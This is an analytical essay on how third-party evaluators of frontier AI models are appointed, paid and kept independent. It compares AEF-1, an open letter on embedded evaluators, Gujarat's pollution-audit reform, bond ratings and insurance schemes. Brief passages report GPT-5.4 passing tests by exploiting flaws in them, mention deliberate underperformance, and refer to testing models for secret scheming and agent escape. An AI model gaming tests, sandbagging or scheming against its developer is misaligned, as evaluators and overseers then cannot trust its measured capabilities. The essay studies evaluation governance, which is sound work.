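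Critics answer that letting developers choose their auditors can undermine the rest of an audit law. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the bond-rating industry's mistakes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted, and each agency knew that a strict rating might send the seller to a rival. Siegel-Singh would rather have companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, which is one of several ways to end direct payment by developers.

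AI developers can shop around for auditors more discreetly than bond sellers could for ratings. Without asking for a favourable report, a company can speak to three auditors about their methods and hire the one that plans to interview the fewest engineers. Rules against shareholdings and success fees wouldn't cover this, because the chosen auditor may own no shares, charge a flat fee and sincerely believe in its methods.

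Another criticism is that compulsory audits may be shallow. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Both could be right, because a legal duty forces reluctant companies to have an audit but may lead companies that had invited evaluators in order to learn something to treat them as a formality.

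The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit report may become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in litigation. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers secret. Any competent lawyer would say the same, but a developer that follows this advice has a reason to prefer an auditor who writes cautiously and to give that auditor no more than the law requires. Amerada had similar fears when it told its auditor, Arthur Young, to keep the audit papers from the IRS.

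Of the arrangements compared below, only Article 92 always takes the choice of examiner away from the developer.

| | Who appoints | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication | Who can punish or dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer, under a legal duty, with its own security rules | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | The developer can replace the auditor; the attorney general can seek fines from the developer |
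| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer, by agreement | The client receives the report and need not publish it | The developer can hire someone else; the state can end a designation or registration |
| EU code of practice | The developer, with reasons to the AI Office | Usually the developer, though the code doesn't settle it | The developer, under its commitments | The evaluator and the developer by agreement; after release, the developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days | The developer by not choosing the evaluator again |
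| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission, on whose behalf the experts work | The developer, which risks a fine if it refuses | The Commission | The Commission can replace its experts and fine the developer |
| AI Act, Article 31 certifiers | The company, except for some systems for public authorities | The company | The company, if it wants a certificate | The certifier issues or refuses the certificate; its full assessment stays largely confidential | The company by going elsewhere; the state by ending the designation |
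| White House accord | Left open, so in practice the developer | Left open, so in practice the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer can replace the auditor; nobody can enforce the promise |

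## Rules that evaluators have written for themselves

Illinois and the EU have left open much of what makes an evaluator independent, and evaluators have begun to write the missing rules themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, which now has twelve member organisations, published the standard AEF-1. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

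### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluator

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, including a checklist. The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman quotes AEF-1's main rules on independence to attack them in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Under Section 2.2 of AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Under the checklist, this includes disclosing whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also declare any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in it, but may continue the work after doing so.

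SecureBio has adopted AEF-1, so AEF-1 is probably the source of the 20-day access guideline that NPR mentioned. SecureBio still got only four days with Astra, but the guideline gave readers a figure to compare that with.

An evaluator's answers to the AEF-1 checklist are of little use unless readers can see them. METR published a completed checklist with its Frontier Risk Report. But the report has unmarked gaps, so a completed checklist doesn't show readers everything a developer removed.

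The Forum counts SecureBio, METR and Transluce as early adopters. Each evaluator fills in the checklist about itself, and no outsider is known to compare the answers with the evaluator's records. So far, readers like Bak-Coleman have done the checking, and they can use only what is public.

### Five conditions for working inside a developer

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter to developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

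1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Leading developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and give them no reward that depends on the findings.
2. **Variety.** Each developer lets in several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints. They may report where they disagree with one another or with the developer's staff.
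3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the board. The developer can redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Developers do not punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have some protection against lawsuits and can count on keeping their funding.
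5. **Access.** Evaluators can use what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can use, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' sensitive data can be an exception.

The first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what the evaluator finds. The hypothetical evaluator with a $2 million contract up for renewal would meet this condition, although it could still lose the next contract for being honest.

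The ban on other significant business is stricter. It would bar Accenture from evaluating Anthropic because the two have a joint business group. It could also bar Apollo from evaluating a developer that became a large customer for Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product. How far the ban reaches would depend on what counts as "significant", which the letter doesn't define.

The letter mentions lawsuits and lost funding as forms of retaliation, but it leaves out the one that is easiest to hide, which is choosing a different evaluator next time. A developer that dislikes a report can do this and give any reason, or none.

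More than 100 people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 200 have now signed, according to Transluce's page. They signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't bind their organisations. Some of them would also gain from it, because it urges every leading developer to bring in several organisations like Transluce, Vals AI and FAR.AI, whose chief executives all signed. A developer could fairly point this out, though it doesn't make the conditions wrong.

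In November, two months after the letter, Transluce accepted terms at OpenAI that fell short of it, with broader redactions and less access than an employee has. The letter places most of the duties on developers, so the failure to meet them was OpenAI's, and Transluce did publish its terms. Even so, the letter's conditions can hardly be called a minimum if Transluce, the Forum's own founder, accepted less.

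### Rival drafts

Developers have their own view of what outside evaluators are for. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (unrelated to the AI Evaluator Forum), distinguishes three jobs in its August 2025 report. An outsider can confirm that the developer's own tests were sound, examine its claims by different methods, or add expertise and staff that it lacks. The Forum stresses "methodological independence", meaning that outsiders choose their own tests. An evaluator who chooses her own tests can still depend on the developer for her fee and her next invitation. The third job hardly requires independence, since it involves helping the developer do its own assessment.

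The same report says that outside assessments complement internal work and can't replace it. It describes what the member companies do "where appropriate" but prescribes nothing.

OpenAI published principles for third-party assessments in September 2026, after Altman promised employee-like access. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists them. Some use the same words as the letter, but they give OpenAI far more discretion.

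| | The Forum's letter | OpenAI's principles |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators examine | Models, serious incidents and the company's practices, by any reasonable method | Clearly defined requests that both sides have agreed |
| Access | Equal to that of senior risk assessors on the staff | Proportionate, within limits set by law, security and intellectual property |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, with redactions on five listed grounds | Responsible publication that protects sensitive and confidential information |
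| Money | No rewards that depend on findings, no other significant business | Evaluators should be independent |

Somebody has to decide what access is "proportionate" to the question, and in November OpenAI decided. Agreeing on the question in advance has advantages, because a vague assignment can take up four months and settle nothing. But the evaluator then can't follow up on an unexpected finding without asking OpenAI first.

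Apollo Research also starts from agreed questions, but its reason is that a developer can't easily dismiss a finding that one of its own claims is false. Apollo's principles cover only the danger that a model secretly works against its developer. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify each of the developer's safety claims and publish the results. Apollo also wants the findings to influence the developer's decisions. None of the letter's five conditions requires this, so a developer could meet all five, publish an alarming report in full and still launch the model.

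In their January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, rather than a minimum. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, which summarises the paper, lists independence among its eight principles of audit design, which also include rigour and access to information.

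Levels would make it harder to pass off a brief test as a thorough one. If METR's early pilots had carried a published level, METR would not have had to explain that they were not audits. Its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report would have fallen short of the top level, because a developer could have gamed the review. But a developer could still advertise that it had passed an audit and disclose the level only in the small print.

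An evaluator can follow every rule on independence and still get a wrong result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR estimated the length of the tasks GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by how long they would take a human. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those passes were excluded. The playbook recommends that evaluators always check for such exploits and report what they find. It also covers refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

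The advice is sensible, and OpenAI is well placed to give it. OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding software. This makes good technical sense, since a crude setup can make a dangerous model look harmless. But it means the company under test is helping to write the test method, and a profession would normally want its own members to do that.

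### Job offers, old employers and rival investors

Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection to AEF-1 is that its question about employment covers only current jobs. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

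He gives three examples. While METR was investigating the speed of Anthropic's research, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR still recorded "No" on simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but METR's checklist for the report doesn't show his recent job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

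These examples are well sourced, mostly from the pages of the people and organisations concerned. That also weakens the first example, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, which means METR did not hide them. AEF-1's general rule requires evaluators to disclose any relevant conflict, and METR could say that it obeyed that rule while answering the narrower question literally.

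The general rule is the best defence of AEF-1, but it works only if the evaluator recognises a conflict unprompted. Cunningham's absence from the checklist suggests that evaluators can fail to do so even at an organisation as open as METR. A question about the past four years would be easy to add. Disclosure may also not be enough for a job negotiation. The international code for accountants requires firms to have audit staff report such talks, so that the firm can take those staff off the work, and California's AB 1405 will forbid the talks during an audit.

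None of the three examples shows that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman goes too far when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". METR concluded that Anthropic was accelerating more than the company had estimated, and a captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish that.

He also notes that section 2.2 forbids control by the tested company but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman concedes that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. In its letter, the Forum objects more broadly to ownership or governance by any leading developer, though it's unclear whether a small shareholding counts.

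The American heart associations let an expert with links to the maker of a competing drug discuss a guideline, but not vote on the recommendations affected by those links. An evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how the company works while others write the conclusions.

Shares held by relatives are another gap. AEF-1 deals with shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly, but Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of a founder who gives his shares to his sister. No question on the checklist would reveal the transfer.

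### Shared donors and careers

Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in late November, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that most of the Forum's members belong to one network, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he then wrote a second post, on its loopholes.

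He names two people. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. He signed the Forum's letter as co-founder of a third organisation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight AI Standards, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, a charity associated with effective altruism.

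The organisations' own websites describe both careers. Bak-Coleman's larger chart of connections needs more caution, because he built it with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes.

Hedley's example also shows that a career can reveal little about someone's sympathies. In 2025 he was among the former OpenAI employees who publicly urged state attorneys general to stop the company's move away from nonprofit control. Former staff are often a developer's harshest critics. Bak-Coleman anticipates this objection and says he is criticising the structure, not individuals. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities paid for the environmental inspectors.

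Under METR's policy on staff conflicts, the test is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details. Bak-Coleman extends this test from staff to donors. The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, since many reasonable people would want to know whether an evaluator's largest donor owned part of the developer. METR refuses gifts from the leading developers' employees, but an early investor may own far more of a company than most of its employees do.

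It's harder to say whether donors' money pushes evaluators toward leniency or alarm. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic gains from a mild report on the company, but may have funded evaluators out of fear of AI and be hoping for an alarming one. David Sacks complained that METR shares Anthropic's worries, which is nearly the opposite of the usual charge that a captured overseer is too lenient. The two pressures don't cancel each other out, but they make it risky to assume that a shared donor makes an evaluator lenient.

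Shared donors also reduce the value of a second opinion. The Forum's second condition calls for several evaluators with differing viewpoints, so that one can catch another's mistake. If METR, Transluce and a third organisation reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence when they share advisers and donors. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator rely on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards. METR has varied donors, so it probably meets the first recommendation. But even if every evaluator had several donors, they could all depend on the same few.

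Two easy changes would address much of the criticism. AEF-1 could require evaluators to ask their main donors about any stakes they hold in AI companies and to publish the answers, and members could list the directors and advisers they share.

### What a licence would add

At a workshop in October 2024, Deborah Raji, who has audited AI systems, named the lack of a standard certification process as an obstacle, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). AEF-1 has since standardised some of the paperwork, but it hasn't made evaluation a profession like accountancy, where the state decides who may practise and can bar people from practising.

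Anyone may call themselves an AI evaluator, whereas accountants need a degree and an exam before they can sign an audit. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have, so some entry requirements may come from there. An exam would need agreed answers, but Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who studies evaluations, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kinds of AI effectively, so an exam written now might mostly test whether candidates knew the methods of 2026.

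Inspection is also difficult because an AI evaluator's working papers are full of the developer's secrets. An accounting inspector can read the working papers from an old audit, but an inspector sent by the Forum would have to ask Anthropic for permission to see what METR's embedded staff see there. Even their colleagues at METR can't see it. Voluntary rules can't overcome this, so proper inspection would need either a law or a clause in every access agreement.

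The Forum would also have little power to discipline evaluators. An accountant who breaks the rules can lose the licence and, with it, the right to do the work. The Forum could only disown an offender, who could go on testing models for any developer willing to let her in. A developer that had just received a flattering report would have little reason to object. The Forum's members would have to judge one another, and some have shared a director or adviser.

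Liability is the one area where an evaluator's legal position somewhat resembles an accountant's. As in *Ultramares*, an evaluator who knowingly gives a false answer on a published checklist risks a fraud claim if somebody relies on it and loses money. Failing to follow AEF-1 isn't itself illegal, but if a commercial evaluator falsely advertised that it did, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. The commission has little authority over genuine nonprofits.

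An evaluator who hides a job offer today will probably face no consequences unless a colleague or a blogger finds out. If one does, the evaluator may have to correct the report and could lose donors and readers' trust, which are serious losses for an organisation that depends on its reputation. Evaluators who publish more are also more exposed to these losses, because they are easier to catch. Bak-Coleman could compare METR's checklist with its staff's careers because METR had published the checklist. Irregular, by contrast, would not tell a reporter whether its faulty tests had affected other clients.

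Under full licensing, the few hundred people in the field would have to write the entry rules for their future competitors, and they might well define competence as whatever they already do. Reid Southen, the artist whose work exposed Midjourney's copying, would never have qualified. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The center is a member of the Forum, and Bak-Coleman exempts it from his criticism.

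Rules on conflicts of interest can come before an exam, because checking whether someone has a job offer from Anthropic, for example, takes no science of evaluation. California will enforce some rules of this kind through its register of auditors from 2029, though only for audits of compliance with state law. Accountants also wrote their own ethics codes long before Congress gave an outside board the power to punish them, which it did only after Enron. Much of the later law built on those codes.

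## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

Evaluators' own rules and most of the new laws leave developers free to choose their evaluators, and usually to pay them too. Other trades mostly work the same way. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that in every market for outside audits they knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor. They helped create an exception among factories in western India and measured its effects.

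### Factories and their auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system a factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state pollution board. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

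Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The pollution board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The economists and the board then tried a different system at 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 factories under the new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

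1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each factory, which had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

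Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system to find out how honest those audits were. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of factories over the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory obeying the rules. Under the new system the figure was 23 percentage points lower, or about 5%.

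Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also inflated the 0.21 estimate, which drops to 0.14 or 0.11 when the economists cap the most extreme readings.

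The dirtiest factories risked the most from an honest report. When the board's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board responded with a closure warning or a power cut more than 70% of the time. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system produced the results, because the researchers introduced the lottery, the pooled fee and the back-checks together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at once, so there was no proper comparison group.

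Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If back-checks were the only change, factories would still choose lenient auditors, so auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. If nobody checked their work, auditors might pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the factory. Assigning auditors by lottery wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements. A legislator who copies only the payment pool therefore can't cite Gujarat as proof that it will work.

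The study covered two years and warns that back-checkers might in time start colluding with auditors. The board was convinced enough to adopt random assignment, a set fee and rechecking by academics across the state in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

### Bond ratings and who pays for them

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The Congressional Research Service (2024) counted ten recognised agencies in the United States, with the three largest (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) earning 91% of the revenue. Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s, but now the company or government that issues a bond normally pays for its own rating.

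S&P began charging issuers for ratings in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the change, they rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds where S&P had more to gain by pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring higher fees. The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category.

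Ratings can be higher without being less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became better at predicting default relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Perhaps the fees funded more analysis, or issuers shared more confidential information with agencies they had hired. METR's position inside Anthropic is similar in that cooperating with the developer gives it information that a hostile outsider would not get.

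Later evidence is harder to explain without favouritism. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls. Disney had a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind, and a downgrade from A to A- could have cost it about $225,000 a year. Rating agencies were slower to downgrade clients when the downgrade would cost them more. A one-standard-deviation increase in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade by about a quarter, and the effect was strongest for the agencies' most profitable clients.

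S&P and Moody's both reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings they gave mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their promises of impartiality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the favouritism weakened afterwards, at least in the market for these loans. The settlements and promises apparently did little to reduce it while clients still paid the agencies.

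Going back to having investors pay for credit ratings would not remove bias either. An investor who already owns a bond would like its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that analysts favour the financial positions of the investors who pay them, though less so when a company's other investors are sophisticated enough to notice. Reformers who change the payer therefore still have to ask what result the new payer wants.

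In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a public body, instead of the issuer, choose which credit rating agency rates each structured finance product (an investment built from bundled loans such as mortgages). According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the version Congress enacted required the SEC to study the idea and then put it into effect unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better.

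The staff study, the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), carries a notice that the commission had expressed no view on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff compared an assignment system with two milder reforms and recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC adopted other rules for rating agencies in 2014 but never put the assignment system into effect. Issuers kept choosing their raters because the regulator could keep studying the alternatives, so an AI law that leaves assignment to a later study may well let developers keep choosing their evaluators.

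### A fund that developers pay into

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, move them to a different developer after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

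The evaluator would instead answer to the fund's board. The board presumably wants credible reports, but it also needs contributions to continue, and these aims conflict when a report angers a contributor. If five developers pay equal shares and one leaves in protest, the fund loses a fifth of its budget. Board members can avoid that without suppressing anything, by choosing assessors known for tact or commissioning studies of less awkward questions.

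Developers may also help to choose the board. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first funding. That may be the quickest way to start, but the founding members would then be the companies being evaluated. The plan allows philanthropic donations to make up for a lost contributor, although some donors may own shares in developers.

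Even so, a fund would have one important advantage over direct hiring. An evaluator who upset one developer could still get work from the fund testing another's systems. The angry developer could do much less damage to the evaluator because it would first have to persuade the fund's board.

### A levy with evaluators assigned by the state

A legislature could make the payments compulsory and have a regulator assign the evaluators. Gujarat's statewide system works much like this. J-PAL reports that factories pay a fixed cost for their audits and that software assigns the auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the officials can decide who audits whom. A compulsory levy would also prevent a developer from withholding its share in protest, just as listed companies cannot withhold the levy that funds the American accounting board.

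Here the evaluator now answers to the regulator, which wants to find violations but also to avoid blame, stay within its budget and keep its political superiors content. An administration that reportedly removed CAISI's director over his links with Anthropic might also influence which evaluators the regulator certifies. Choosing evaluators at random from the certified list offers little protection if officials have already excluded the ones they don't want.

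Officials might also prefer to run the evaluations themselves. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, cites a study of nine auditing regimes in which public bodies, or private ones appointed by the state, tended to do more of the work where risks were high and information was sensitive. Both conditions apply to tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. But heavy public involvement can make a system less efficient, according to the same study. Governments also already struggle to match developers' salaries.

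The way the state calculates the levy also affects the pressure on the evaluator. Trout (2024) proposes compulsory fees that rise with the risk a developer's models create, and in exchange the government would cover some of the losses from a disaster. Developers would then save money if they became safer, but also if an evaluator merely judged them safer. A finding could therefore be worth millions to the company under test, much as Disney's rating was worth money to Disney. A flat levy puts less pressure on the evaluator but gives developers less reason to become safer.

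### Private regulators in competition

In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private regulators compete for AI developers' business. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a ceiling on some risk, and license regulators to achieve them. The regulators would write the detailed rules and check that developers followed them. Each developer, including Anthropic, would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the government could revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the results.

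This approach is attractive because private firms can pay for scarce experts and revise their rules faster than a legislature can. Lawmakers have begun to take up the idea. According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the proposed FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers retain licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers, and a Connecticut pilot lets the state approve up to five verifiers.

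A private regulator would answer to both the government, which controls its licence, and the developer, which provides its revenue. The government wants low risk without having to do the checking itself, while the developer wants cheap, undemanding oversight. LawAI objects that because developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers' financial interests could conflict with high standards.

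The history of credit ratings supports this objection. Herpfer and Maturana cite research showing that the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings fell when competition from Fitch increased. Competition improves a product when customers want it to be good, but issuers buying ratings and developers buying oversight may prefer leniency.

The government is supposed to prevent this by judging private regulators on their results. That would work reasonably well for frequent problems, such as leaks of customers' data, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose developers under a strict regulator have a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and those under a lenient one have a 5% chance. After five years, the lenient regulator would still have a 77% chance of a clean record, and most developers might have chosen it by then.

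Revoking a licence would also be hard. If a state had only three or four licensed verifiers, losing one could leave several developers without oversight while the others looked for staff. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, accepts in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that only government can license and de-license them, and that private oversight has no consequences unless the law holds developers liable for harm. The scheme therefore needs a competent public regulator, even though it was meant to reduce the need for one.

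### Insurers with their own money at risk

LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to buy cover against the harm its models might do, and the insurer would inspect the developer or hire evaluators to do it. An insurer that accepted a flattering report and charged too little would have to pay when the models cause harm. None of the other schemes makes the evaluator's employer pay for a mistake in this way.

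Insurers have sometimes made people safer. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist recall that the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. In another article, LawAI explains that insurers have a motive to reduce risk because they can then offer cheaper policies, win customers and pay fewer claims.

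The three advocates of AI insurance work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if the law required developers to buy insurance. Trout's later study, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), states that the company did not fund the research but gives a contact address there.

Under compulsory insurance, the evaluator answers to the insurer. The insurer wants to avoid paying claims, which is close to wanting to prevent harm but not the same, partly because every policy has a limit. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, preventing an expected $500 million of damage a year. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $10 billion would save an expected $50 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to insist on the safeguard if it cost $200 million a year.

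Developers have the same problem with liability. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that a company can't pay more than it has, so it has little financial reason to guard against losses beyond that amount. The article cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Neither a developer nor its insurer could cover a disaster on that scale. The government could cover more, but Trout concedes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

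AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. This ensures that the money exists and gives investors a reason to study the risk. Their losses are still limited to what they put in.

Insurers also pay only when the law makes their customer liable. According to Noema, people harmed by AI generally have to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. This is hard to prove when an AI agent escapes, because the precautions against that are so new. If the victims can't win in court, the insurer loses nothing and has less reason to demand better tests.

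Insurers also might not look closely. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still learned mainly to price the risk, not to check what customers were doing about it. An AI insurer could likewise raise its premiums, exclude the worst dangers from coverage and never hire a serious evaluator.

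An insurer also has little reason to publish its evaluators' findings. A report on a weak safeguard could help victims sue its customer, and the insurer would have to pay the damages. Compulsory insurance could still be useful for limited damage with a clear victim, like the break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026, but it is a poor way to warn people about a catastrophe.

The table below answers the five questions for each proposal. Where the proposals leave a power open, it gives the most likely holder.

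| | Pooled fund | Levy with assignment | Licensed private regulators | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The fund | The regulator, perhaps by lot | The developer, from a licensed list | The insurer |
| Who pays | Developers, through the fund | Developers, through a compulsory levy | The developer | The developer, through its premium |
| Who grants access | The developer | The developer, under a legal duty if the law includes one | The developer, as a condition of the licensing law | The developer, as a condition of cover |
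| Who controls publication | The fund and the evaluator | The regulator | The private regulator, under the terms of its licence | The insurer and the developer |
| Who can punish or dismiss | The fund, by choosing others; developers, by leaving the fund | The regulator | The government, by revoking the licence; the developer, by switching | The insurer |

### How far Gujarat carries over

Gujarat had hundreds of factories to assign, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. An evaluator assigned by lot would keep evaluating the same developers, and its staff might hope to work for one of them. The lottery would still stop a developer from dropping a critical evaluator. But nobody could test the reform as well as the economists did in Gujarat, because with six developers split into two groups of three, one unusual company could determine the result.

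Auditors were also easier to replace in Gujarat. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at factories in the study, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. Most could measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. AI evaluators are more specialised. SecureBio tests models on biology, Irregular tests them on hacking and Apollo tests them for scheming. A lottery among all evaluators would assign some of them work they can't do, while a lottery within one speciality might have only two or three entrants. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in trades where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give evaluators more time to become friendly with the developer's staff.

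The back-checks raise a different problem, because experts disagree about what to measure in AI. A pollution limit is a number, and two competent people who sample the same chimney within days should get similar readings. But METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved when METR changed which passes to count. A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that the companies building the models also decide "what counts as passing". If evaluators earned a bonus for matching a back-check, they might copy the standard method and avoid unusual tests that could find something new.

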